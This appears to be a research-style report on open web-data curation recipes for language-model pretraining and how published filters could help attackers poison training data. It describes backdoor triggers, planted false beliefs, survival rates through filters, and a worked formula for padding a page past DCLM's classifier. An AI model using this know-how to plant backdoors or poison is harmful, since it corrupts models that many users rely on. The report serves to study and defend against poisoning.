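# Open data-filtering recipes and the poisoning of language-model training data

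## What is a curation recipe, and how could someone poison the data it produces?

A curation recipe is the ordered series of steps, rules, classifiers and thresholds that a developer uses to turn a raw crawl of the web into text for training a language model. Most large AI companies describe theirs only in outline. A few groups publish the full recipe and its code, among them the makers of DCLM and FineWeb, two large public corpora, and of Olmo, a family of open language models. Data poisoning means deliberately planting text that changes how a model behaves after training on it. Someone who wants to plant such text on the web can run a published recipe on a draft to see whether the recipe would keep it.

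Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model starts from random internal settings and gains most of its general ability by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that companies often check their post-training data by hand, but that a pretraining corpus is too large to check. Outsiders can therefore poison pretraining data more easily than post-training data.

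Most open corpora are built from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. The archive dates from 2007 and holds over 300 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*. The crawl of 5 to 18 October 2026 alone collected 2.16 billion pages from 34.3 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Much of this is menus, keyword lists, adverts and copies of other pages, which a curation recipe is meant to remove.

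### One page's way through a recipe

Suppose a gardening site has an article on pruning apple trees, with a menu above it, adverts beside it and readers' comments below. Unless the site's owner has asked crawlers to stay away, Common Crawl may fetch the page and store its raw HTML. The first step in curation is text extraction, in which a program keeps what looks like the main text and discards menus and other boilerplate. An attacker's text has to survive this step to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that readers' comments usually do. Adverts from automated ad networks do not, because their content never appears in the text that the scraper recovers.

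Next, a small model estimates how likely the text is to be in the language the developer wants. The recipe for Dolma 3, the Olmo project's corpus, keeps an English page only if that estimate exceeds 0.65.

Rule-based filters then drop pages that are too short, have too many symbols for their number of words, repeat themselves, or come from an address on a blocklist. None of these rules depends on what the page means. Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, makes its text by chaining together words that tend to follow one another. The result is incoherent, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that almost all of it passed one widely used set of rules, because it has the same mix of words and symbols as ordinary prose. Real technical documentation often failed the same rules because too many of its "words" contain no letters.

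Deduplication compares the page with the rest of the crawl and removes copies and near-copies. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an account of how the company built the corpus of that name, explains that the web is full of mirrors and templated pages, and that removing them tends to improve a model and reduce how much text it memorises. An attacker who serves one page under a thousand addresses therefore gains little. But a short comment posted under a thousand different articles can survive, because many recipes compare whole documents and the articles differ. When Graf and colleagues ran their simulated comments through document-level deduplication, just as many survived as without it.

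In many newer recipes, the final filter is a quality classifier, a model small enough to run over billions of pages and trained to distinguish examples its makers consider good from ordinary web text. It gives each page a score, and the page stays in the corpus if the score reaches a keep threshold. DCLM keeps only the top-scoring tenth of the documents that reach the classifier (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024, *DataComp-LM*).

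Recipes differ in the order of these steps, and some leave one out or add others. A page that passes every step may still not be used for training, because the developer decides how much of the corpus to use and what to mix with it. For their experiments, Zhang, Rando and colleagues drew a sample of about 5% of an earlier version of Dolma. If the apple-tree article had been in that corpus, it would most likely have been left out of the training data.

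The steps all measure form. They rest on the assumption, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues state outright, that a document's surface quality reflects its content. A tidy article that gives the wrong month for pruning will pass every filter that an equally tidy article with the right month would pass.

### What a poisoned document is for

A poisoned document is one that somebody plants to change how a model trained on it behaves. Many are meant to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues built three backdoors. When the trigger was present, one was meant to make the model answer in gibberish, another to make it repeat its private instructions, and a third to make it comply with harmful requests. Without the trigger, the models poisoned to produce gibberish wrote text that the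 researchers could not distinguish from a clean model's in their test, so a developer who does not know the trigger could run the usual benchmarks and notice nothing.

A planted false belief has no trigger, so it affects every user who asks about the subject. For example, the attacker may want the model to favour one company's printers or give the wrong answer about which of two rivers is longer. Researchers measure the effect by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the same answer with the names swapped. A false belief is easier to discover by accident than a backdoor, but the documents that carry it may be harder to filter because they can consist entirely of ordinary sentences.

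General degradation is a cruder attack that aims to make the model worse at everything, or at some broad task such as programming, by feeding it text that is wrong. Poison Fountain, a web service for site owners who object to AI crawlers, generates technical prose and code with deliberate mistakes. Three annotators working for Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 322 of its documents and found at least one defect in 68% of them. The researchers did not train a model on the output, so their study does not show whether the text harms one. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the web already contains many honest mistakes, and a campaign of general degradation has to add noticeably to them. A backdoor avoids this problem because its trigger can be a phrase that almost nobody else writes.

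### What the attacker controls

In the simplest case, the attacker controls only some of the text on some web pages. Graf and colleagues assume an ordinary web user who posts comments on other people's sites, probably with automated tools. The site's owner decides whether to have a comment box. Common Crawl, or the developer's own crawler, determines which pages enter the archive, and the developer chooses the extraction program, the filters and the sample. The attacker cannot see the training code or the model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues add that the attacker cannot control the order of the training documents or the post-training, which may weaken what the model learned in pretraining.

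Someone who owns a website can do more, because they control the page's length, layout, punctuation and number of links, which are most of what the rule-based filters measure. Getting into the archive is still partly a matter of luck. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues followed eight public addresses that people on Reddit had described as serving poison or crawler traps, and found archived output from only three. One of the others blocked the AI crawlers it was meant to target. Another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved the page without its content. A third had no record in the archive.

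Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the exact filter, as anyone does who targets a model with a published recipe, and can reword a draft until its score clears the threshold. Even this attacker can't test a single draft against deduplication, which depends on everything else in the crawl. Most model makers disclose less. The training sets of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models are not public, Li and colleagues note, and the documentation describes them coarsely if at all. An attacker targeting one of these models can use a surrogate, a public filter that stands in for the secret one.

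How well an open recipe stands in for a private one depends on how much the two share. The open recipes DCLM and FineWeb share quite a lot, since both start from Common Crawl and took rules from an older corpus, RefinedWeb. If companies' private recipes are based on the same public work, a draft that passes the open rules has a fair chance of passing the private ones. Passing one quality classifier is less likely to mean passing another, because each learns from the examples of good text its makers chose. An attacker with neither rules nor a classifier to test against has to write something that looks like a decent web page and post a lot of it. That may not be much of a handicap if the filters mostly reward decent-looking pages.

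### How web poisoning came to look feasible

For years, research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could get anything into a real dataset. It described two ways to do so and estimated the cost of one.

One poisoning attack targets image datasets such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images afresh, and by then some of the listed domains have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can choose what it sends to downloaders. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains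 from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and answered each one with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months.

They then used their own machines to simulate the poisoning. For each of ten target pictures, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the altered data. The model gave six of the ten pictures the attacker's chosen label.

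Wikipedia was the other target, and it matters more for language models. Developers take its text from periodic snapshots instead of the live site. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. Because the snapshots proceeded through the articles in a predictable order, an attacker could time an edit to be captured. Carlini and colleagues estimated, using only public edit records and without editing any articles, that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents could be poisoned this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

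These percentages are the average chance, across articles, that a well-timed edit would make it into the snapshot. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who tried to edit the whole encyclopedia would run into rate limits and bans long before reaching 6.5% of it. But they also assumed one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could keep trying on the few articles that mattered.

Julian Togelius, who researches AI at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that finding the lapsed addresses, buying the domains and preparing the material would probably take an attacker more effort than it was worth. Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper objected, in a note attached to it, that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks. Both objections have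 some merit, and the researchers' own search for real attacks slightly supports Togelius's view. They searched two of the image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and found only one, which belonged to a speculator showing adverts.

The repairs were fairly simple. Six of the ten datasets now include a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, so downloaders can reject any that have changed. This check can exclude much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original exactly. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking the articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until trusted editors had time to clean it.

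Neither remedy works for Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues concede that a general web crawl has no trusted original to compare against, no curator who would recognise a malicious edit, and no limit on how much a page may legitimately change between visits. Yet Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Recipes also filter Common Crawl more heavily than any other source, and the 2023 study did not examine whether planted text would survive the filters.

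Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain and two crawler traps in the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026. They also scanned more than 443 million documents in the released FineWeb corpus and found a single page of Nepenthes text. This is a small amount, and it came from tools whose operators publish what they are doing. Someone targeting a particular model would have reason to be quieter and more careful, and an obvious precaution would be to check drafts against a published filter. That might not help much. It helps only if many drafts would otherwise fail and the changes that get a draft past the filter leave the poison in it working.

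Discarding most of a crawl could make the remaining poison matter more, or it could mainly leave less of it. DCLM kept 3.8 trillion of its initial 240 trillion tokens, about 1.6%. If poison survived at the same rate as everything else, its share of the corpus would not change, but the number of poisoned documents would fall about sixtyfold. Poison designed to pass the filter would survive more often than clean text, so its share would rise. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor whatever the size of the model, which suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

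## What do the open recipes disclose, and how do their filters score a page?

DCLM and FineWeb disclose much more than their code. DCLM's recipe produces the DCLM-Baseline corpus. Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu by keeping only the educational pages from FineWeb.

| | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing code | Public | Public | Public |
| Quality classifier | Public, 2.39 GB | None; rules only | Public, 438 MB |
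| Classifier's training examples | Sources and selection rules | None | Sampling method, grading model and grading prompt |
| Keep threshold | Top 10% of scores | A numerical limit for each rule | Grade of 3 out of 5 |
| Resulting data | 3.8 trillion tokens, with scores | 15 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens, and a looser version of 5.4 trillion |

DCLM's classifier is a single file, *fasttext-oh-eli5*, published on Hugging Face under the DCLM team's account, mlfoundations. Its MIT licence lets anyone run it for any purpose. The team gives the threshold for keeping a page only as a percentile, but the DCLM Team's *DCLM-baseline* includes the classifier's score for each of its roughly three billion documents, so anyone can look up the lowest score that was kept. Li and colleagues also released a list of all 416 experiments they ran and the unfiltered pool, 340 terabytes of compressed text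 hosted by Common Crawl, so outsiders can compare the recipe's input with its output page by page.

FineWeb is just as open. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues published the code, the threshold for every rule and the models they trained to test each step with their paper, *The FineWeb Datasets*. Hugging Face's *fineweb-edu-classifier* release includes the weights, the training scripts and the prompt that produced the grades.

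The published recipes don't let anyone alter a finished corpus. DCLM's pool stops at the end of 2022, partly because Li and colleagues wanted to keep out text written by language models, and Olmo 3's web pages stop at 31 December 2024. A page posted today can enter only a later corpus, built from newer crawls. The recipes still matter to someone posting such a page because developers keep reusing them.

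### FineWeb's rules

FineWeb has no quality classifier, so it keeps or drops a page based on features a program can count. Penedo and colleagues took some of the rules, with their limits unchanged, from MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model, and others from C4, a corpus released in 2019. The C4 rules drop any page that contains a curly bracket, which usually means computer code, or the printers' dummy text "lorem ipsum". The researchers left out the C4 rule that improved their test models most. It deletes every line that doesn't end in punctuation and would have removed about 30% of the text.

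The FineWeb team then developed its own rules. It measured more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl and picked out values that were common in the worse version and rare in the better one. The team tested the 16 resulting candidate rules by training small models on 28 billion tokens of filtered text, and kept three. FineWeb drops a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. An ordinary essay in full paragraphs would pass all three even if its author didn't know about them.

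The limit for near-copies is less definite. FineWeb's deduplication is meant to catch pages that are at least 75% alike. For each page, the program computes 112 numerical fingerprints from runs of five words and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as copies if all eight fingerprints match in any group. If *s* is the similarity of two pages, the chance that the program catches them is

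1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

Hugging Face works this out as 56% for pages that are 70% alike, 77% at 75% and 98.8% at 85%.

FineWeb removes duplicate pages only within each crawl. A page that stays online unchanged can therefore enter the corpus once for every crawl that visits it, and FineWeb covers 96 crawls. Hugging Face first tried removing duplicates across all the crawls, but the resulting model was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. In one old crawl, the tenth of the text that survived had more adverts and keyword lists and was worse than the nine-tenths removed, because good pages tend to stay online and get copied. Since FineWeb keeps copies from different crawls, one poisoned page that stays online could supply many encounters (occasions on which a model trains on a poisoned document).

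### How DCLM's classifier turns words into a score

Li and colleagues built DCLM's classifier with fastText, a program that sorts texts into categories. Joulin, Grave and colleagues designed fastText for speed, and in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) they report that it sorted half a million sentences in less than a minute on an ordinary processor. At that speed, anyone with a laptop can score a draft almost instantly.

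Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 400,000 examples, half labelled as high quality and half as ordinary web text. They took 100,000 of the high-quality examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers for training assistants. The other 100,000 came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example paired a question with its highest-scoring answer. The researchers used only threads with at least three comments, a question score of at least zero and a best-answer score of at least five.

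The ordinary examples were random pages from an earlier version of the researchers' own filtered crawl. They had extracted the text of these pages with a program that removes more menus and other boilerplate than the one they used on the main pool. They suspect this helped, because a classifier trained on ordinary examples with many menus might have learned to score pages by their menus instead of their main text.

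This classifier therefore favours text that resembles a helpful answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), which still treats the DCLM classifier as a standard method, notes that the good examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text rather than encyclopaedic or book-like prose. A chatty explanation of photosynthesis may well outscore an encyclopaedia article on it. Half of the good examples came from language models, so a page written by a chatbot also has some advantage.

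To score a page, fastText splits it into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. During training it has learned a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each of them. It averages the vectors of all the words and pairs on the page. A linear layer, which multiplies these averages by fixed weights and adds up the results, then produces two totals: *g* for "good" and *w* for "ordinary web". Finally, a function called softmax turns the totals into a probability:

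score = eᵍ / (eᵍ + eʷ)

The score depends on the gap between the two totals, *g* − *w*. If they are equal, the score is 0.5. Each extra point of *g* − *w* multiplies the odds that the page is "good" by e, which is about 2.718.

The pairs give the classifier a little information about word order, which it would otherwise ignore. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, adding them raised the average score on 22 core benchmark tasks from 40.0 to 41.0. There are too many possible pairs to store a vector for each, so fastText assigns them to a fixed number of vectors, and unrelated pairs sometimes share one.

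### Scoring four words by hand

The text "Why do leaves fall" has four words and three pairs of adjacent words, so fastText averages seven vectors. Real vectors usually have about a hundred numbers each, but in this example they have two, *a* and *b*, and the linear layer computes *g* = 2*a* + *b* and *w* = *a* + 2*b*. All the values are invented.

| Word or pair | *a* | *b* | Push towards "good" (*a* − *b*) |
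|---|---|---|---|
| why | 2 | −1 | +3 |
| do | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| leaves | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| fall | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| why do | 3 | −1 | +4 |
| do leaves | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| leaves fall | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The averages give *g* = 2 and *w* = 1. The score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73.

The last column simplifies the calculation. With these weights, *g* − *w* equals *a* − *b*, so the average push is enough to compute the score. The same simplification works for any fastText classifier with two labels, however long its vectors are. Each word or pair reduces to one number, and the score depends only on the average of those numbers. Anyone with the weights can work out how much each word raises or lowers the score.

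Deleting "why" also deletes the pair "why do". The remaining five pushes add up to zero, and the score falls to 0.50. Deleting "fall" removes its push of −2 and also the +2 push of the pair "leaves fall", so the total stays at 7. That total is now spread over five entries instead of seven, so the average rises to 1.4 and the score to 0.80.

A single word has very little effect on a long page's score. A page of 1,000 words has 1,999 words and word pairs, so "why" and "why do" together would add 0.0035 to the average push, compared with a full point in the four-word text. A short comment under a long article therefore barely changes the article's score. If the article scores high enough to keep, the filter usually keeps the comment too.

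*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) describes a quirk that the example leaves out. fastText adds an end-of-text marker to every document and learns a vector for it as if it were a word. The marker weighs more in a short text than in a long one, so short pages lose points for being short if the classifier has learned to associate the marker with bad text, and gain points if it has learned to associate it with good text.

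### A low score can be enough

A score of 0.73 would be far above what DCLM requires. The recipe keeps the highest-scoring tenth of pages, however low their scores. The public preview of *Zyda 2*, a corpus that reuses DCLM's pages, includes a question about a Mac whose disk had become read-only, which scored 0.11. Another page was kept with a score of 0.053, so the threshold can't be higher than that. The classifier gave that page a 95% chance of being ordinary web text, but DCLM kept it because most other pages scored even lower. In the worked example's terms, an average push of about −2.9 was enough.

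Developers have good reason to keep such a crude filter. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on text from before and after filtering. They tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores about 25%. With the better of two training setups, the filter raised the score from 25.5% to 38.3%.

DCLM also tested filtering by PageRank, which measures how central a site is in the network of links. It divided pages into fifths by PageRank and trained a model on each fifth. None did better than a model trained on a random sample from all five, so the DCLM recipe does not use PageRank. A page on an unknown site has the same chance of selection as an equally well-written page on a famous one, unless its site is on the blocklist.

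### How FineWeb-Edu grades a page

Penedo and colleagues trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier to predict the grades given by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger language model from Meta. They had the larger model grade 460,000 random pages from one 2024 crawl for educational value, from 0 to 5. They prompted it to build up each grade by adding points one criterion at a time, and to focus on primary-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

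Grading all of FineWeb with a 70-billion-parameter model would have been far too expensive. The researchers instead took the company Snowflake's small embedding model, which converts a text into numbers representing its meaning, and added a layer that computes a grade from those numbers. They trained only the new layer, using 410,000 of the grades, and checked it on the other 50,000. Scoring the whole corpus took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

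The program rounds each grade to a whole number and keeps pages that get at least 3, so an unrounded grade just above 2.5 is enough. This threshold removed 92% of FineWeb. Hugging Face chose it as a compromise, because a stricter threshold made models better at questions of knowledge and reasoning but noticeably worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. A threshold of 2 also worked well, so the company released that version too.

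The classifier reads only the beginning of a page. Snowflake gives 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 English words, as the regular limit for this family of embedding models. When a user asked about longer pages, Hugging Face replied that it cuts them off at the limit (divonysus, in *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*). Li and colleagues ran FineWeb's extraction program on a sample of the crawl and found that the average page was 1,179 tokens long. The classifier would read less than half of a page that long.

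DCLM's classifier has no such limit, since it averages over every word. A harmful paragraph at the end of a long page would therefore change the page's DCLM score slightly but would not affect its FineWeb-Edu grade.

A page's subject, as well as its style, affects whether the filter keeps it. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu and found that filtering had raised the share of pages about education, history, culture and politics, and lowered the share about business, entertainment and travel. A false claim about a medieval battle therefore probably has a better chance of reaching the training data than one about a hotel.

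### How later recipes reuse these parts

Some developers reuse DCLM's classifier. IBM's corpus *GneissWeb* (2025) uses it unchanged, alongside a second fastText classifier trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had graded as educational. A page written to score well on DCLM's classifier would therefore get the same score from it in GneissWeb, but the second classifier would score the page too.

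Other recipes use the same method with different training examples. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) combined DCLM's two sources of good examples with bad examples from its own crawl. It also tested using the highest-scoring part of its own data as the good examples. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, trained fastText to find mathematics and code, using half a million positive examples for each.

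*MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents a family of models small enough to run on personal devices, criticizes choosing good examples by hand or by asking a language model. Instead, it trains a model on each candidate set to see whether performance improves, then uses the most helpful sets to train the classifier. It repeats the process, feeding the classifier's own selections back into its training. An outsider who knows only that the classifier uses fastText would have a hard time predicting the scores it gives to pages.

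NVIDIA combined several classifiers for its corpus Nemotron-CC because together they find more good pages than any one alone. One of them, the *nemocurator fineweb mixtral edu classifier*, is public. It follows FineWeb-Edu's design but uses grades from a different language model, and its example code also cuts pages off at 512 tokens. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a weighted version of the corpus.

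Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most complete example because its developers also published the training data and the finished models. The filtering described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Rules that closely follow DCLM's reduced these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. Most of the duplicates were exact copies, which made up 67% of the documents that passed the rules.

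Unlike FineWeb, the Olmo recipe looks for copies across all the crawls together, so a page that stays online for ten years counts once. Among near-copies, the recipe keeps the version with the latest crawl date. If somebody makes a small change to an old page, the altered version can therefore replace the original in the corpus.

Ettinger and colleagues then trained a new fastText quality classifier, reusing OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 as good examples and adding UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of conversations with chatbots. These additions brought the definition of good text even closer to what an assistant writes.

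Another classifier sorts the pages into 24 topics, and the recipe ranks the pages within each topic and divides them into 20 tiers by quality. Each topic has its own curve, which sets how much of each tier goes into the training data. The lowest tiers contribute nothing, and pages from the highest tiers appear several times. The score a page needs to be kept therefore varies by topic, depending on how good the other pages on the topic are and how much text about it the developers want. They wanted more science and software than the web supplies. About a third of the 9.7 billion web documents contributed text to the first stage of training.

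An attacker who scores a draft with Olmo's classifier also needs to know where that score ranks within the topic. The rank is not hard to find, because the developers released the pool of documents as well as the classifiers.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that adopts Olmo 3's method of dividing text into 20 tiers and repeating the better ones, but uses a separately trained quality classifier and its own repetition schedule.

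Several of these recipes have produced models that anyone can download. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 66.2% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Open recipes are good enough that developers use them for real models, so an attack on one would affect more than research experiments.

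### How far the classifiers agree

FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on Llama 3's grades, but its results differ from those grades fairly often. Penedo and colleagues compared the two on 50,000 held-out pages and measured an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines the share of the classifier's selected pages that also passed under Llama 3's grades with the share of pages passing under Llama 3's grades that the classifier selected. If both were 82%, nearly one in five of the pages the classifier selected would have failed under Llama 3's grades.

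Classifiers trained on different examples are even less likely to agree. A patient answer to a question about a broken disk can score high on DCLM's classifier and low on FineWeb-Edu's. NVIDIA's gains from combining classifiers for Nemotron-CC support this, since combining them would not have helped if they all chose the same pages.

Criteria that sound sensible can be a poor guide to which pages help in training. Li and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct judge whether pages were well structured, informative and free of harmful content. The pages it preferred trained a model only slightly better than a random selection did, and much worse than the pages that fastText chose for their resemblance to Reddit answers.

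Benchmark comparisons of filtered datasets can depend on the testing program. Li and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on DCLM-Baseline and the other on FineWeb-Edu. With one testing program, the DCLM model scored almost ten points higher on MMLU. With another, which scores the same questions by the probability of the whole answer instead of a single letter, the two models scored about the same.

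To isolate the effect of the classifier, the Beam developers ranked one fixed collection of English web pages with several classifiers and applied the same repetition schedule to each ranking. On general web text, their own classifier was 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's, so a model needed about a quarter less computing to reach the same result. Given a difference that large, the two classifiers must rank the pages in substantially different orders.

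Most quality classifiers probably score a clear explanation above a list of keywords. Their scores probably differ most on middling pages, and with DCLM's threshold at or below 0.053, many pages near the cut-off are middling. If a draft barely passes one public classifier, that is weak evidence that it would pass another. A score near the top is better evidence, but mostly because a draft that scores that high reads like a good page.

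### What closed laboratories disclose

AI companies once described their filters in some detail. Penedo and colleagues recount that OpenAI built the training set for its 2019 model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points. For GPT-3, it trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled that set, Wikipedia or books. DeepMind described MassiveText's rules precisely enough for FineWeb to copy the limits. Li and colleagues first tried to approximate GPT-3's filter with a mixture of Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit and books, then settled on instructions and ELI5 answers.

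By 2024, Penedo and colleagues were describing curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets. Meta disclosed that it had used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3, and Microsoft disclosed that it had filtered the web pages for its Phi-3 models by "educational level". Hugging Face notes that neither company published its classifiers or the filtered text. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own web crawlers, so outsiders don't know exactly which pages enter their filters or which pass.

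Still, one sentence about a method can be enough to imitate it. Meta and Microsoft had mentioned using language models or educational value to select text, and Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu to provide a public version. Someone who wants to poison a successor to Meta's Llama 3 or Microsoft's Phi-3 can use FineWeb-Edu's filter as a surrogate for the company's own, but would still have to guess which model graded the examples, what its instructions were and where the company set the threshold.

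## Does knowing the exact filter help an attacker get text past it?

Knowing the exact filter helps an attacker most with text that would otherwise fail, such as a badly formatted page or poison made of broken phrases. It helps much less with an ordinary-looking comment or article, which may pass without any tuning. The evidence is limited, as only one published study appears to have tuned poison against a public quality filter and then trained a model on the text that passed.

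### What an attacker gains in principle

An attacker who doesn't have the filter gets feedback slowly. They post a text, wait for a crawl to collect it, wait for a developer to train and release a model, and then test the model for signs of the poison. If the poison doesn't show, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the page, a filter dropped it or the model didn't learn from it. With a published filter, the attacker can test thousands of drafts in an afternoon on their own computer, where nobody else sees the ones that fail.

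The attacker also knows the filter's threshold and can stop editing once a draft passes, which helps because each extra change might weaken the poison. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold has to aim for the highest score they can get.

With a linear classifier such as DCLM's, the attacker can even calculate the cheapest fix. The score depends on the average push of the page's words and word pairs. Suppose a page has *n* words and pairs with an average push of *A*, and the threshold corresponds to an average of *T*. If the attacker adds text with an average push of *P*, the number of extra words and pairs needed is

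*m* = *n*(*T* − *A*) / (*P* − *T*)

If the 1,999 words and pairs on a 1,000-word page average −4, the threshold is −2.9 and the added text averages +1, then *m* is about 564, or 282 extra words. The page passes with its original 1,000 words untouched. (The −2.9 is roughly the highest threshold DCLM could have used, and the other values are invented.)

DCLM's developers disclosed what their good examples were, so an outsider without the weights could do something similar by adding a few paragraphs in the style of a Reddit explanation. The weights let the attacker work out how many paragraphs are enough to pass the filter.

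A public design also lets people look for a classifier's biases. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a fastText classifier trained on the same examples of good text as DCLM's. After looking at the pages with the most extreme scores, the researchers suspected that the classifier rated news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. If they are right, a false story would score better as an answer to a question than as a news report.

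FineWeb-Edu's classifier uses an embedding model that interprets words in context, so a word has no fixed effect on the score. An attacker with the weights can instead use gradients to estimate how changing a particular word would change the score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested this method on models that rank search results or rate chatbot answers. The paper also tested a method that needs only the scores, in which a second language model suggests plausible replacement words. This method produces more natural text than the gradient method. A developer who kept a classifier's weights secret but let anyone score a page would therefore still give attackers much of what they need.

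### Why a whole recipe is harder to tune against

A page that scores well on the quality classifier can still be removed by another step. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran DCLM's classifier directly on prose from Poison Fountain, the service that generates faulty text for AI crawlers. The classifier scored 42.6% of the documents above the keep threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. Yet only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain documents survived their reproduction of the whole DCLM recipe. A single rule removed most of the Poison Fountain text that the recipes rejected. It drops a page if too many of its words contain no letters.

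An attacker who knows that rule can write text that passes it, and most rules with published limits are easy to satisfy one at a time. To test how much such details matter, the same researchers imitated the page format of a blogger's crawler trap and filled it with machine-generated nonsense. Then they changed one feature at a time and measured how many pages survived the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM recipes.

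| Page format | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the trap | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Common words such as "the" removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| 60 links per page instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

Under FineWeb, adding final punctuation alone raised the pass rate by 75 percentage points. Knowing this rule helps only an attacker who would otherwise have left out the full stops, and most people who write in paragraphs use them anyway. Tidy formatting barely helped against DCLM, whose classifier had also rejected pages from the blogger's real trap that passed every surface rule.

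An attacker can't control crawling, deduplication or sampling, so knowing the filters improves only the chance of passing them. If a draft already has a 50% chance of passing, perfect knowledge of the filters can at most double the number of copies that reach the corpus.

An edit that helps the text pass one filter can also make it fail another. A list of short facts might read more like a reference work but break FineWeb's rule against pages with too many short lines. After each edit, the attacker has to run the whole recipe again and check that the poison is still intact.

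### Rewording pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how far a change of style alone can raise a page's grade. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and told a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, to rewrite each one like a Wikipedia article, keeping the information and changing only the presentation. They then graded both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers that NVIDIA built for Nemotron-CC.

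| Classifier | Mean grade, original | Mean grade, reworded | Low-scoring pages that reached 3 after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that originally scored 2 or lower. Its figures come from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

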